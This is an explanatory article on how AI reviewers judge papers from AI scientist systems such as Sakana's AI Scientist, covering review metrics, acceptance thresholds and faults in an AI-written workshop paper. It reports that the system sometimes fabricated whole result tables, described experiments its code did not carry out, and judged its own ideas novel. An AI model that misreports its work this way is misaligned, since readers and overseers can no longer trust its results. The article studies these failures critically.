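# AI Reviewers Accepting Flawed Research Produced by AI Scientist Systems

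## How AI-written papers come to be judged by AI reviewers

An AI scientist system is software that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper with little or no human work. It runs on large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that produce text and computer code from written instructions. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and limits it to machine learning, where experiments typically run entirely on a computer. An AI reviewer is a language model instructed to review a paper, usually by giving written comments, scores and a recommendation. Developers often combine the two, using an AI reviewer to score the papers that an AI scientist system writes.

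AI-written papers are judged by AI reviewers largely because the papers are so cheap to produce. DW, the German broadcaster, put the price of a paper from Sakana's 2024 system at as little as $15, and at that price a developer can produce papers much faster than researchers can read them. Sakana AI says it built its own reviewer to evaluate papers at scale "without exhausting human reviewers". Some developers also feed the reviews back to the system that wrote the paper. As *AppliedScientist* (2026) points out, the reviewer then both judges the paper and guides the next revision, so improving the writing system cannot fix the process if the reviewer consistently rewards the wrong changes.

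AI-written reviews also appear at ordinary conferences. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), the detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at one large 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. However, some organisers, including ICML (2026), forbid reviewers from having AI write their entire review.

### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish their main results at conferences. Three of the most prestigious are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which run peer review in much the same way. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the process. Authors upload an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices, and may add code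 and data in a separate file. Several reviewers then read the paper, and each fills in a form with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Each reviewer also gives the paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5.

An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads each paper's reviews and writes a meta-review that turns them into one decision. In 2026 NeurIPS added an early meta-review so that authors learn what might change the outcome before they reply. A discussion follows the reply, and the final meta-review then gives the decision to accept or reject. According to the published timetable (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewing began on 29 May and authors heard the result on 24 September.

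The decision is a matter of judgement, not an average of the scores. NeurIPS tells area chairs to look at the comments more than the numbers, and in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) its organisers told them that their judgement "largely determines our program". Researchers who study AI reviewers often want a more mechanical rule, so they set an acceptance threshold and count a paper as accepted if its score is at or above it.

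ICLR and ICML give their human reviewers demanding instructions. ICLR asks them to determine whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous. ICML (2026) asks them to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results, and warns that this is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing. It also has them score soundness separately from significance, so that an exciting idea cannot make up for a bad experiment.

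Human reviewers check the submitted document. Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires them to read the supplementary material, and NeurIPS makes running the code optional. At both NeurIPS and ICML, a reviewer who rates their confidence 3 out of 5 is stating that the mathematics and other details "were not carefully checked", and the review still counts. Ordinary peer review therefore relies a good deal on trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe.

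A paper that "passed peer review" may have been accepted by a main conference or by a workshop, a smaller themed meeting attached to a conference. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) describes workshop papers as ones whose ideas "may be only partially supported or in progress". Yamada and colleagues report acceptance rates of 70% for one ICLR 2025 workshop and 32% for the main conference that year.

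### What an AI reviewer receives

An AI scientist system usually follows the same steps as a human researcher. It proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs code for an experiment, and keeps notes on the results. A language model then writes the paper from the notes and plots. The system ends up with a PDF and the research artifacts behind it, which are the code, the data and the logs of each run. Each step between the logs and the PDF can introduce differences between what the paper reports and what happened.

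An AI reviewer usually gets only the paper's PDF, or less. Software extracts the text and places it in a prompt with a conference's review form and an instruction to act as a reviewer. The model returns the completed form, with comments, scores and a recommendation. Many designs repeat this several times and merge the results. Yamada and colleagues have a single model write five reviews from identical prompts and then act as the area chair who combines them. Unlike five human reviewers, who bring different training to a paper, five runs of one model differ mostly by chance, so all five may well miss a fault that the model tends to overlook.

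*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts more elaborate designs by stage: a desk check for problems such as plagiarism or statistical slips, a deep review of the content, and a meta-review. For the deep review, some developers use one model, others have it search the literature and tie its comments to what it finds, and others divide methods, experiments and novelty among several agents, which then pool their findings. The outside tools in this survey, such as literature collections, knowledge graphs, checklists and software for reading PDFs and figures, can give the reviewer more information, but they don't rerun the experiment.

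Yamada and colleagues left out the experiment logs to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair, though they grant that logs could enrich the reviews. The choice makes sense for that comparison, but it also gives AI reviewers a limitation that human reviewers accept for lack of time, even though the logs already exist and a developer could provide them.

A smaller problem is that text extraction can strip out the figures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers described figures they had not been given.

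### Predicting, advising and finding errors

"Reviewing" covers three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

In one kind of test, researchers give an AI reviewer old submissions and compare its verdicts with the conference's to see how well it predicts human decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI quality scores correlated only weakly with human judgements and editorial decisions. Yamada and colleagues, however, report that AI verdicts agree with human ones about as well as two human committees agree with each other.

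AI reviewers can also be judged on how useful their comments are. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether individual review comments were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The resulting benchmark measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's comments that pass all three tests, and recall is the share of human comments passing all three that the AI reviewer also makes. AI comments can be helpful without matching human ones. *Prestige over merit* notes that the two overlap only modestly, yet most surveyed researchers found the AI comments helpful.

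*FLAWS* (2025) treats finding a paper's flaws as a task of its own, and describes an experiment by Liu and Shah (2023) on 13 papers with known flaws. GPT-4 struggled to identify the flaws when told to "review the paper", and did better when told to look for errors. A model that misses an error in a general review may therefore still be able to find it. But most AI reviewers produce general reviews, so these misses are good evidence of what happens in practice. *PRISM* (2026) adds to this evidence. Human reviewers' critiques differed in severity and focus between papers that were later accepted and those later rejected, while AI reviewers' critiques were much alike for both groups.

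A paper written by an AI scientist system can describe a valid experiment that its code did not carry out. Suppose such a paper is about recognising birds from sound recordings. It describes 12,000 recordings, with 10,000 used to train the model and 2,000 held back for testing. It reports that the new model names the right species 96% of the time, against 88% for an older method. But one line of the code loads all 12,000 recordings for training. The model has therefore already been trained on the test recordings and their correct answers, so the 96% reflects memorisation. On new recordings it would be right 85% of the time, which is worse than the older method.

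Although the paper's only result is worthless, an AI reviewer gives the paper 5 out of 6 and recommends acceptance. A human committee reading the same nine pages also accepts it, so the AI reviewer predicted the decision correctly. The AI reviewer's comments ask for a test with wind and traffic noise, name a recent method missing from the comparison, and point out an undefined symbol. These comments are correct and the authors welcome them, but none mentions the training data.

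The usual metrics would not detect this failure. If the AI reviewer had found the faulty line and recommended rejection, a researcher comparing its verdict with the committee's would have counted the recommendation as a wrong prediction. Recall would not credit the reviewer for finding the error either, because it counts only points that human reviewers raised, and none of them raised this one.

### Fabricated results, faulty experiments and contradicted claims

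The system ran the experiment in the bird paper and accurately reported the result, but the experiment did not measure what the paper describes. Yamada and colleagues' list of their own system's common failures includes errors in implementing experiments and code that does not correctly carry out the paper's main idea. A reader can spot such a fault only if the text contains some sign of it. If the bird paper had reported 12,000 recordings in total, with 12,000 used for training and 2,000 unseen ones for the test, the numbers would not have added up and a careful reviewer could have asked why. The paper's actual description has no such inconsistency, so the fault is visible only in the code.

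A result is fabricated if nobody ran the experiment or if it differs from what the experiment produced. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when a run crashes and the model writing the paper fills the empty table with plausible figures. A reviewer can sometimes detect fabrication by arithmetic. For example, accuracy on a test of 40 recordings must be a multiple of 2.5%, so a reported 93.4% is impossible. Without such errors, a paper with fabricated results looks the same as one with real results, and a reviewer has to check the logs or repeat the experiment to tell them apart.

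Claims that contradict a paper's own data are the kind of flaw that a text-only AI reviewer should be best able to catch. For example, the abstract might report better results for every species while the table shows worse results for owls. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages, without code or special knowledge, unless the contradiction appears only in a figure it never received.

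### How researchers measure the failures

The false acceptance rate is the share of papers that a reviewer accepts among those that should be rejected under some stated standard. In papers, it is often called the false positive rate. If 30 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, and an AI reviewer accepts 24 of those 30 and 21 of the other 70, its false acceptance rate is 21/70, or 30%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. Here those shares are 24/30 = 80% and 49/70 = 70%, so balanced accuracy is 75%. Averaging them prevents a reviewer from scoring well by rejecting every paper. Such a reviewer would be right about 70 of these 100 papers, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as random guessing.

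A false acceptance rate of 30% means that the reviewer accepts 30% of bad papers, not that 30% of accepted papers are bad. In the example, 21 of the 45 accepted papers are bad, which is nearly half. If only 10 of the 100 papers had deserved acceptance, the same reviewer would have accepted 8 good papers and 27 bad ones, so more than three quarters of its accepted papers would have been bad. Anyone who uses an AI reviewer to filter a large batch of mostly weak papers is in this second situation.

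Yamada and colleagues take their human baseline from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent roughly a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. If the first committee's decisions are treated as correct, the second accepted 96 of the 558 papers the first had rejected, a false acceptance rate of 17%, and 99 of the 206 the first had accepted. Balanced accuracy is about 0.65 (Yamada and colleagues give 0.66). These figures measure how far two committees agree about which papers to accept. They don't show how many of the papers had faulty experiments, and neither does an AI reviewer's score against conference decisions.

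To measure how well a reviewer catches errors, researchers need papers with known errors, often ones they inserted themselves, called planted errors. The detection rate is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. If 20 papers contain one planted error each and the reviewer reports 7 of them, the detection rate is 35%. A reviewer could raise this rate by listing dozens of suspicions per paper, so it has to be read alongside a count of false alarms. A reviewer that detects a problem may also still accept the paper. It can raise an integrity concern, which is a written remark that results may be fabricated or unsupported, and in the same review score the paper above the acceptance threshold.

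## Sakana's AI Scientist and its built-in reviewer

Sakana AI and its academic partners have described the AI Scientist in three main papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented the first version, which could only modify a small working experiment that a human had supplied. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in version 2, and human reviewers at a workshop scored one of its papers above the acceptance threshold. Yamada and colleagues' March 2026 paper in *Nature* covers both versions and adds a newer reviewer and new tests of its accuracy. The system has had an Automated Reviewer from the start, and Sakana AI's claims that paper quality rises with better models and more computing power are based on this reviewer's scores.

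### The 2024 version

A user of the 2024 version supplies a code template, such as a program that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. A language model proposes about fifty ideas for changing the program and scores each from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, then edits the template and runs up to five experiments per idea, retrying up to four times if one crashes. It keeps notes on the results and uses them to fill in a blank conference paper section by section. The finished paper goes to the Automated Reviewer, which at that time ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

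Lu and colleagues examined one of these papers closely. It proposed a change to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The new design had two branches, and an extra layer was supposed to enlarge the input to the second one. The code turned each pair of numbers into four but then used only the first two, so the enlargement had no real effect. The paper also reported a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset, even though the error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093.

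The Automated Reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection, but the review that Lu and colleagues print mentions neither fault. It criticizes the paper for thin theory, simple datasets, heavy computing requirements and too few supporting experiments. It also asks for a clearer account of an "autoencoder aggregator", a component that appears nowhere in the printed code changes. Lu and colleagues say that the reviewer partly caught the first fault by asking for more detail about the enlarging layer, but the printed review contains no such question. The failure to catch the false "improvement" is more telling, because a reviewer could see from that sentence alone that the number had moved the wrong way.

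Some early papers contained fabricated results. The writing prompt always required ablation studies, which remove one component of a method at a time to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues report that they solved this by instructing the system to include only results it had directly observed. They still advise readers to check the code before trusting the reported results, and to treat the papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

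### Where one model judges another's work

Version 2 writes its own starting code and relies more on judging models. In the setup that Yamada and colleagues describe in *Nature*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiment code, and OpenAI models do most of the judging.

| Point in the pipeline | Judge | Work under judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty check | o3 | Its own research ideas | Drops ideas too close to published work |
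| Code critique | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code | Adds a critique to the record of the experiment |
| Figure critique | GPT-4o | Plots of the results | Can mark the experiment as faulty |
| Choice of best experiment | GPT-4o during the search, an unnamed model at the end of each stage | Competing experiments | Decides which experiment the system develops further |
| Final review | o4-mini | The finished PDF | Gives scores and a decision to accept or reject |

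For the novelty check, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The 2024 version allows ten rounds of searching, and each search returns the abstracts of the top ten results. Although prompted to be "a harsh critic for novelty", the models judged most of their own ideas novel. With the diffusion template, Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 49 of its 51 ideas novel and GPT-4o judged 41 of 51. GPT-4o also judged all 51 of its ideas novel with a template on how small networks learn arithmetic. Version 2 searches while forming the idea, so it can change direction earlier.

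The experiments then go through four stages: a working prototype, a search for good settings, the main experiments and the ablation studies. Within each stage, the system tries many variants of the code in parallel and builds on the ones it selects. It first checks whether each variant crashes, which doesn't require a model's judgment. If the code runs to the end, o3 critiques it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that incorrect implementations were hard to catch and suggested a reviewer that checks code. The o3 critique addresses this weakness, but Yamada and colleagues still list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures.

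GPT-4o flags unclear labels, missing legends and misleading displays in the plots. While the system writes the paper, GPT-4o compares each figure with its caption. These checks improve how the results look and how well the text matches them, but a clean, correctly labelled plot can still show the output of a faulty experiment.

GPT-4o decides which variant to develop by considering performance metrics, how the training went and the quality of the plots. According to Yamada and colleagues' supplement, a language model sets the metrics immediately after the idea. Selecting for performance can favour a bug over correct code. In the earlier bird-song example, the program that had trained on its own test recordings scored 96%, and a correct version would have scored 85%. A judge comparing those two numbers would keep the faulty program unless the code critique had caught the error and the judge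 gave the critique enough weight.

The system also repeats its chosen experiments with different random starting points and reports the average and spread of the results. This guards against a lucky run but not against a bug, because a bug would affect every repetition.

A language model then condenses the experimental notes, and the writing model works from this summary. The final reviewer, o4-mini, does not receive o3's critique of the code.

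### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a decision

The prompt describes o4-mini as an AI researcher reviewing a submission to a prestigious venue, and includes the paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and limitations, with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, the NeurIPS scale at the time, and a preliminary decision. After five such reviews, the model acts as area chair and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

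Lu and colleagues tested the GPT-4o reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. Combining five reviews made the results steadier but did not noticeably improve accuracy. Showing the model one example review and having it reconsider its own answer each improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

The choice of acceptance threshold mattered much more. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o's own accept or reject decisions, the false acceptance rate was only 4%, but the reviewer rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. When they instead counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance, the false acceptance rate rose to 31% and the false rejection rate fell to 39%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's own decisions accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and Lu and colleagues had to raise its threshold to 8 to get usable results. A developer can therefore make the same reviewer stricter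 or more lenient by changing the threshold, without making it any better at telling good papers from bad.

### The test against human decisions

For the *Nature* paper, Yamada and colleagues compared the o4-mini reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. They tested it separately on papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model may have seen during training together with ICLR's decisions, and on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. Their main results are below. The false rejection rate is the share of ICLR-accepted papers that the reviewer rejected.

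| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting every paper, ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

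On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as human reviewers, but it errs toward acceptance while they err toward rejection. It accepts 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejects 17% of the papers that ICLR accepted, compared with 52% for humans. The margin of error on its 52% acceptance rate is ten percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference from the human rate.

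Sakana AI writes in its announcement of the *Nature* paper that the reviewer "matches human performance". That is a fair description of its balanced accuracy, although the company quotes the 69% from the older papers rather than the 66% from papers the model could not have seen. But it poorly describes how the reviewer treats papers that a conference would reject, which matters most for keeping bad research out.

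Sakana AI also points out that the reviewer's F1 score is higher than the human one. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that the reviewer accepted. It tends to be higher in a sample with a larger share of deserving papers. Rejecting every paper in the 2025 sample would have been right 56% of the time, so ICLR had accepted 44% of them. In the NeurIPS experiment, the first committee had accepted only 27%. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would have an F1 score of 0.61, compared with the human committees' 0.49. Human committees with the same error rates as in 2021 would reach about 0.57 on that sample. The Automated Reviewer's 0.67 is still higher, but so is the 0.61 from accepting every paper.

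"Wrong" in all these figures means disagreeing with a human decision, and a second human committee often disagrees with the first. Some of the Automated Reviewer's false acceptances must therefore be decent papers that ICLR rejected by chance.

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports how area chairs explained such disagreements. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. A conference rejection can therefore reflect a broken experiment, a dull idea or bad luck, and the 52% covers all three.

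The human figures also come from a different conference, year and set of papers. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison inexact. They defend it by arguing that no other main machine-learning conference releases all its decisions as ICLR does, and that no other modern experiment has measured human consistency this way.

Some details of the NeurIPS experiment probably make the human committees look slightly worse than they are. The 17% figure excludes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues include those papers and estimate a 14.9% chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper. Authors whose papers were duplicated also knew that two committees were reading their work. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores, which may have made the committees disagree more. Correcting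 for these details would slightly widen the gap in false acceptance rates.

### One hundred papers, ten of them good

Suppose a developer has 100 papers, and 10 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the roughly 55 accepted papers would deserve it. Reviewers with the human error rates would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others, so 24% of the roughly 20 accepted papers would deserve it.

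A paper drawn at random from the pile has a 10% chance of being good. Acceptance by the Automated Reviewer raises that chance by only five points, to 15%, and acceptance at the human rates raises it by fourteen, to 24%. Neither gives much assurance that a particular accepted paper is good.

The Automated Reviewer does better as a first filter. It rejects 45 papers, fewer than 2 of them good, whereas reviewers with the human rates reject 80, about 5 of them good. A developer who intends to read every accepted paper might well prefer the Automated Reviewer, since it nearly halves the reading and keeps most of the good work. If the process ends at acceptance, however, the developer is left with 47 bad papers and no way to tell them from the 8 good ones.

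This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same on a different mix of papers, which is doubtful for the AI Scientist's own output. Most of the system's papers are weaker than a typical ICLR submission. In the *Nature* paper's experiments on computing power, the average scores were between about 3 and 4 out of 10, so the Automated Reviewer would probably reject most of them. The 52% applies better to papers that read like ordinary conference submissions. AI-written papers read more like these as they become more polished, whether or not their experiments have improved. Yamada and colleagues validated the reviewer against decisions on papers written by people, so its error rates on AI-written papers are unknown.

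### Do newer models write better papers?

One of the main claims in the *Nature* paper is that the AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying models do. Yamada and colleagues ran the system with models ranging from GPT-4 to 2025 releases, had the Automated Reviewer score the papers, and plotted the scores against each model's release date. Scores rise with release date, which accounts for about half of their variation (R² = 0.517). The trend is statistically significant, although each point averages only three or six papers. Scores also rise when the system is allowed to try more variants of an experiment. Yamada and colleagues conclude that future versions will be "substantially more capable", and Sakana AI calls the pattern a "scaling law".

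The data show only that o4-mini gives higher scores to papers from newer models. Either better science or better writing would produce that pattern. Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that papers from DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 often lacked whole sections and results, and that GPT-4o frequently failed to produce a document that would compile. Llama's diffusion papers averaged 2.3, compared with 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. A model that reliably finishes its papers, labels its figures and avoids obvious contradictions will score higher even if its experiments contain as many hidden bugs as before.

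Averaging over many papers does not solve this either. It reduces the random error in the scores, which is large. On the ICLR 2022 papers, the GPT-4o reviewer's score had a correlation of only 0.18 with the average human score, although the correlation between two individual human reviewers was even lower, at 0.14. But if the reviewer consistently gives extra credit for fluent prose, the average includes that extra credit in full. It also includes any preference o4-mini may have for text from models that resemble it.

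There is a little human evidence for the claim. Lu and colleagues looked through the 2024 papers themselves and also ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and GPT-4o second. However, they do not describe a blind rating, and the two models came out within weeks of each other, so the ranking is not evidence of progress over time. The workshop submission can't settle the question either, because all three papers came from version 2, with no older version for comparison.

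Newer models write better code, so they probably also run somewhat better experiments. Confirming this would require human experts to score papers from older and newer models without knowing which was which, and someone to check whether each paper's code did what the text described. Without that evidence, the graph can't show whether newer models run fewer faulty experiments or whether the faults are just harder to see.

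### An outside test of the 2024 version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report an independent test of the system's first version. They ran it with GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Baumgart, then a third-year undergraduate, set up the system and wrote the template, a simple program that predicts film ratings from a standard dataset. The team supplied two seed ideas, and the system added ten.

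The novelty check classified all twelve ideas as novel, including several well-known techniques. One of the seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a recently published way of testing a model with fewer repeated runs. Semantic Scholar had papers containing that exact term, but the system neither detected the overlap nor cited them.

Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors. Others ran but gave meaningless results. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to try four values of e but left it at 2 throughout, and it did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper made the e-fold method look more accurate than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can only save energy. Another paper claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, but did not discuss the increase in memory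 use.

Four of the seven finished papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. Some had more obvious defects, such as missing figures and a conclusion section that still held the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

The Automated Reviewer rejected all seven papers, giving it a perfect false acceptance rate of zero. But its reviews did not identify any of the serious faults that Beel and colleagues had found, including missing sections, repeated text and flawed results. A common criticism was that the research used a single small dataset, which was true but resulted from the human-written template. A reviewer that rejects a paper for using one small dataset could accept the same faulty experiment if it were run on three datasets.

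Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five that a conference had accepted and five that it had rejected. The reviewer rejected nine and accepted one that the conference had rejected. (Beel and colleagues count four human-accepted papers among the nine, but their other figures imply all five.) This suggests that the seven earlier rejections were due more to the reviewer's general strictness than to flaws in those papers. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o, without an adjusted threshold, accepted very few bad papers but rejected three quarters of the good ones.

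Beel and colleagues acknowledge that using a single dataset, research area and template limits how far their findings extend. Ten human-written papers are also too few to estimate an error rate. The specific faults are easier to trust than the percentages, because anyone can inspect the code that Beel and colleagues published.

The *Nature* paper does not cite this evaluation or respond to it directly. Version 2, released about two months after the evaluation, addresses some of the same weaknesses, since it needs no template, searches the literature while forming ideas and checks its figures. The limitations that Yamada and colleagues list also overlap with what Beel and colleagues found. The reviewer has also changed. The one Beel and colleagues tested rejected nearly everything, while its o4-mini successor accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, so their results are weak evidence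 of how often the current reviewer would accept a flawed paper.

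## The AI-written paper that passed workshop review

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by version 2 of the AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The reviewers were people, so the case shows what can pass human review rather than how AI reviewers fail. Sakana AI's researchers also checked the paper's code and published the faults they found. An AI reviewer that receives only the PDF would also miss any fault that shows only in the code.

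### How the papers reached the reviewers

The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers cooperated fully, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. All sides agreed in advance that Sakana AI would withdraw any accepted paper, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones.

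*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how people chose the three papers. The system proposed about twenty ideas based on the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to favour real-world fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas, ran the whole pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text, code or results. In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues give three criteria for the selection: the idea had to fit the theme, the formatting had to be correct, and the code had to run without errors and correctly implement the idea.

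The team compares this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They also argue that the same papers would have existed without the selection, alongside others. That supports their claim that the system wrote the accepted paper by itself. But experts had discarded the weaker manuscripts, so the result doesn't measure how often the system's unfiltered papers would pass. The team acknowledges this, saying they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review.

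The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the acceptance threshold.

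Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper before any meta-review. The company acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it, although they told the team they would very likely have accepted it.

At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, an author submitting three typical papers would expect about two acceptances and have a 97% chance of at least one. Even at the main conference's 32% rate, the chance of at least one would be 69%. One acceptance in three is therefore below the workshop's average, though an author with three typical papers would have about a 22% chance of doing no better.

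### What the paper claimed

The paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows the digits and the plus sign can work out 3+4 without having seen that sum, but neural networks often struggle with this. The AI Scientist tested whether an extra penalty during training would help.

It used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, its hidden state, after each one. Training normally adjusts the network to reduce the error in its answers. The paper describes adding a penalty for large changes in the hidden state between one symbol and the next:

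total loss = prediction error + λ × average squared change in the hidden state

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that a gradually changing memory would build up its representation of an expression piece by piece.

The training set had 1,000 arithmetic expressions, such as 3+4 and 7*2, and the test set had 200 that were supposedly not in the training set. Without the penalty, the network answered about 84% of the test questions correctly. A larger λ reduced the changes that the penalty measured, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. The paper reports that the network did worse on expressions with more operators, with or without the penalty. It concludes that such a penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalization, a negative result that suited the workshop.

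### The faults in the paper

Yamada and colleagues published the paper with margin notes and separate reviews of its text and code. The table lists the main faults they found and whether a reader of the PDF alone could have noticed them.

| Fault | Visible in the PDF? |
|---|---|
| Many test expressions were also in the training set | Only as a clue in the sample expressions |
| The penalty acted on a different part of the network from the one in the formula | Barely; one appendix passage hints at it |
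| The text says an attention mechanism made little difference, but the figure shows a large improvement | Yes, in an appendix |
| The text gives a baseline accuracy of 84%, but the figure it refers to reaches only about 40% | Yes |
| A caption describes falling accuracy, but the plot shows rising error | Yes |
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its 1997 inventors | Yes |
| Some of the listed training settings differ from those in the code | No |

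The most damaging fault is that the training and test sets overlap. The code that generated the expressions picked two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator at random. With two operators, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions, yet the system drew 1,000 for training. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with two operators and report that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

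The real overlap is probably much higher. After 1,000 random draws from 162 expressions, the chance that a given expression has never been drawn is about 0.2%, so almost every test question would also be in the training set. The 57% figure matches the result of counting each repeated test expression once but still dividing by all 200. Even with four operators, there are only 324 expressions, and the training set would contain about 95% of them.

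This undermines the paper's main conclusion. The experiment was supposed to measure how the network handles new combinations, but the test contained almost none, so the results don't show whether the penalty helps with them. The earlier bird-song example had the same kind of fault.

A careful reader could have become suspicious of the paper's two sample expressions. Each consists of two single digits and one operator, and there are only a few hundred such expressions, too few for 1,000 different training examples plus 200 unseen ones. But the paper also mentions nesting and expressions with several operators, which would allow many more combinations, so a reader would have needed the code to be sure. The data had no nesting, and the code that Yamada and colleagues print puts only one operator in each expression.

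The fault in the penalty was even harder to see. The formula refers to the hidden state, but the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it. This pulls the embeddings of neighbouring symbols, such as 3 and +, closer together. It may simply have made the symbols harder to tell apart, which could explain why accuracy sometimes fell. Yamada and colleagues treat the mismatch mainly as unclear writing and recommend better notation, but it also means the system never tested the method in the paper's formula. Correct code was one of the selection criteria, so either the check missed the mismatch or it did not seem serious enough to exclude the paper.

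The attention result is the clearest error that a reviewer could have caught by comparing the text with the figure. Attention lets a network weigh all the symbols in a sequence when it produces an answer. The paper reports that adding it gave about the same accuracy as the baseline, but the accompanying figure shows 100%. When Yamada and colleagues reran the experiment, attention raised the LSTM's accuracy from 85% to 100%, and from 0% to 56% with numbers from 10 to 19.

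### What the reviewers noticed

Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed Yamada and colleagues to publish their reviews. Neither review mentions any of the faults in the table. The reviewer who gave a 7 described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, as the paper did, and asked for more intuition about why it should work. The reviewer also wondered whether transformers, a type of network built around attention, would do better, which suggests they missed the appendix, where a version with attention scored 100%.

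The other published review has a score of 6 and is two short paragraphs long. The reviewer rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, which on this form means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

According to Yamada and colleagues' summary, the reviewers wanted a better justification for the penalty, tests on other kinds of network, and a wider range of tasks. The requests were reasonable, but in them the reviewers mostly asked for additions to the experiment and did not question whether it worked. The Automated Reviewer's comments had the same weakness in the outside test of the 2024 version.

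The team's own review gave the paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by conference standards. They called it technically sound even though they knew about the overlap. That seems generous, since the paper was about unseen combinations and most of its test set also appeared in the training data.

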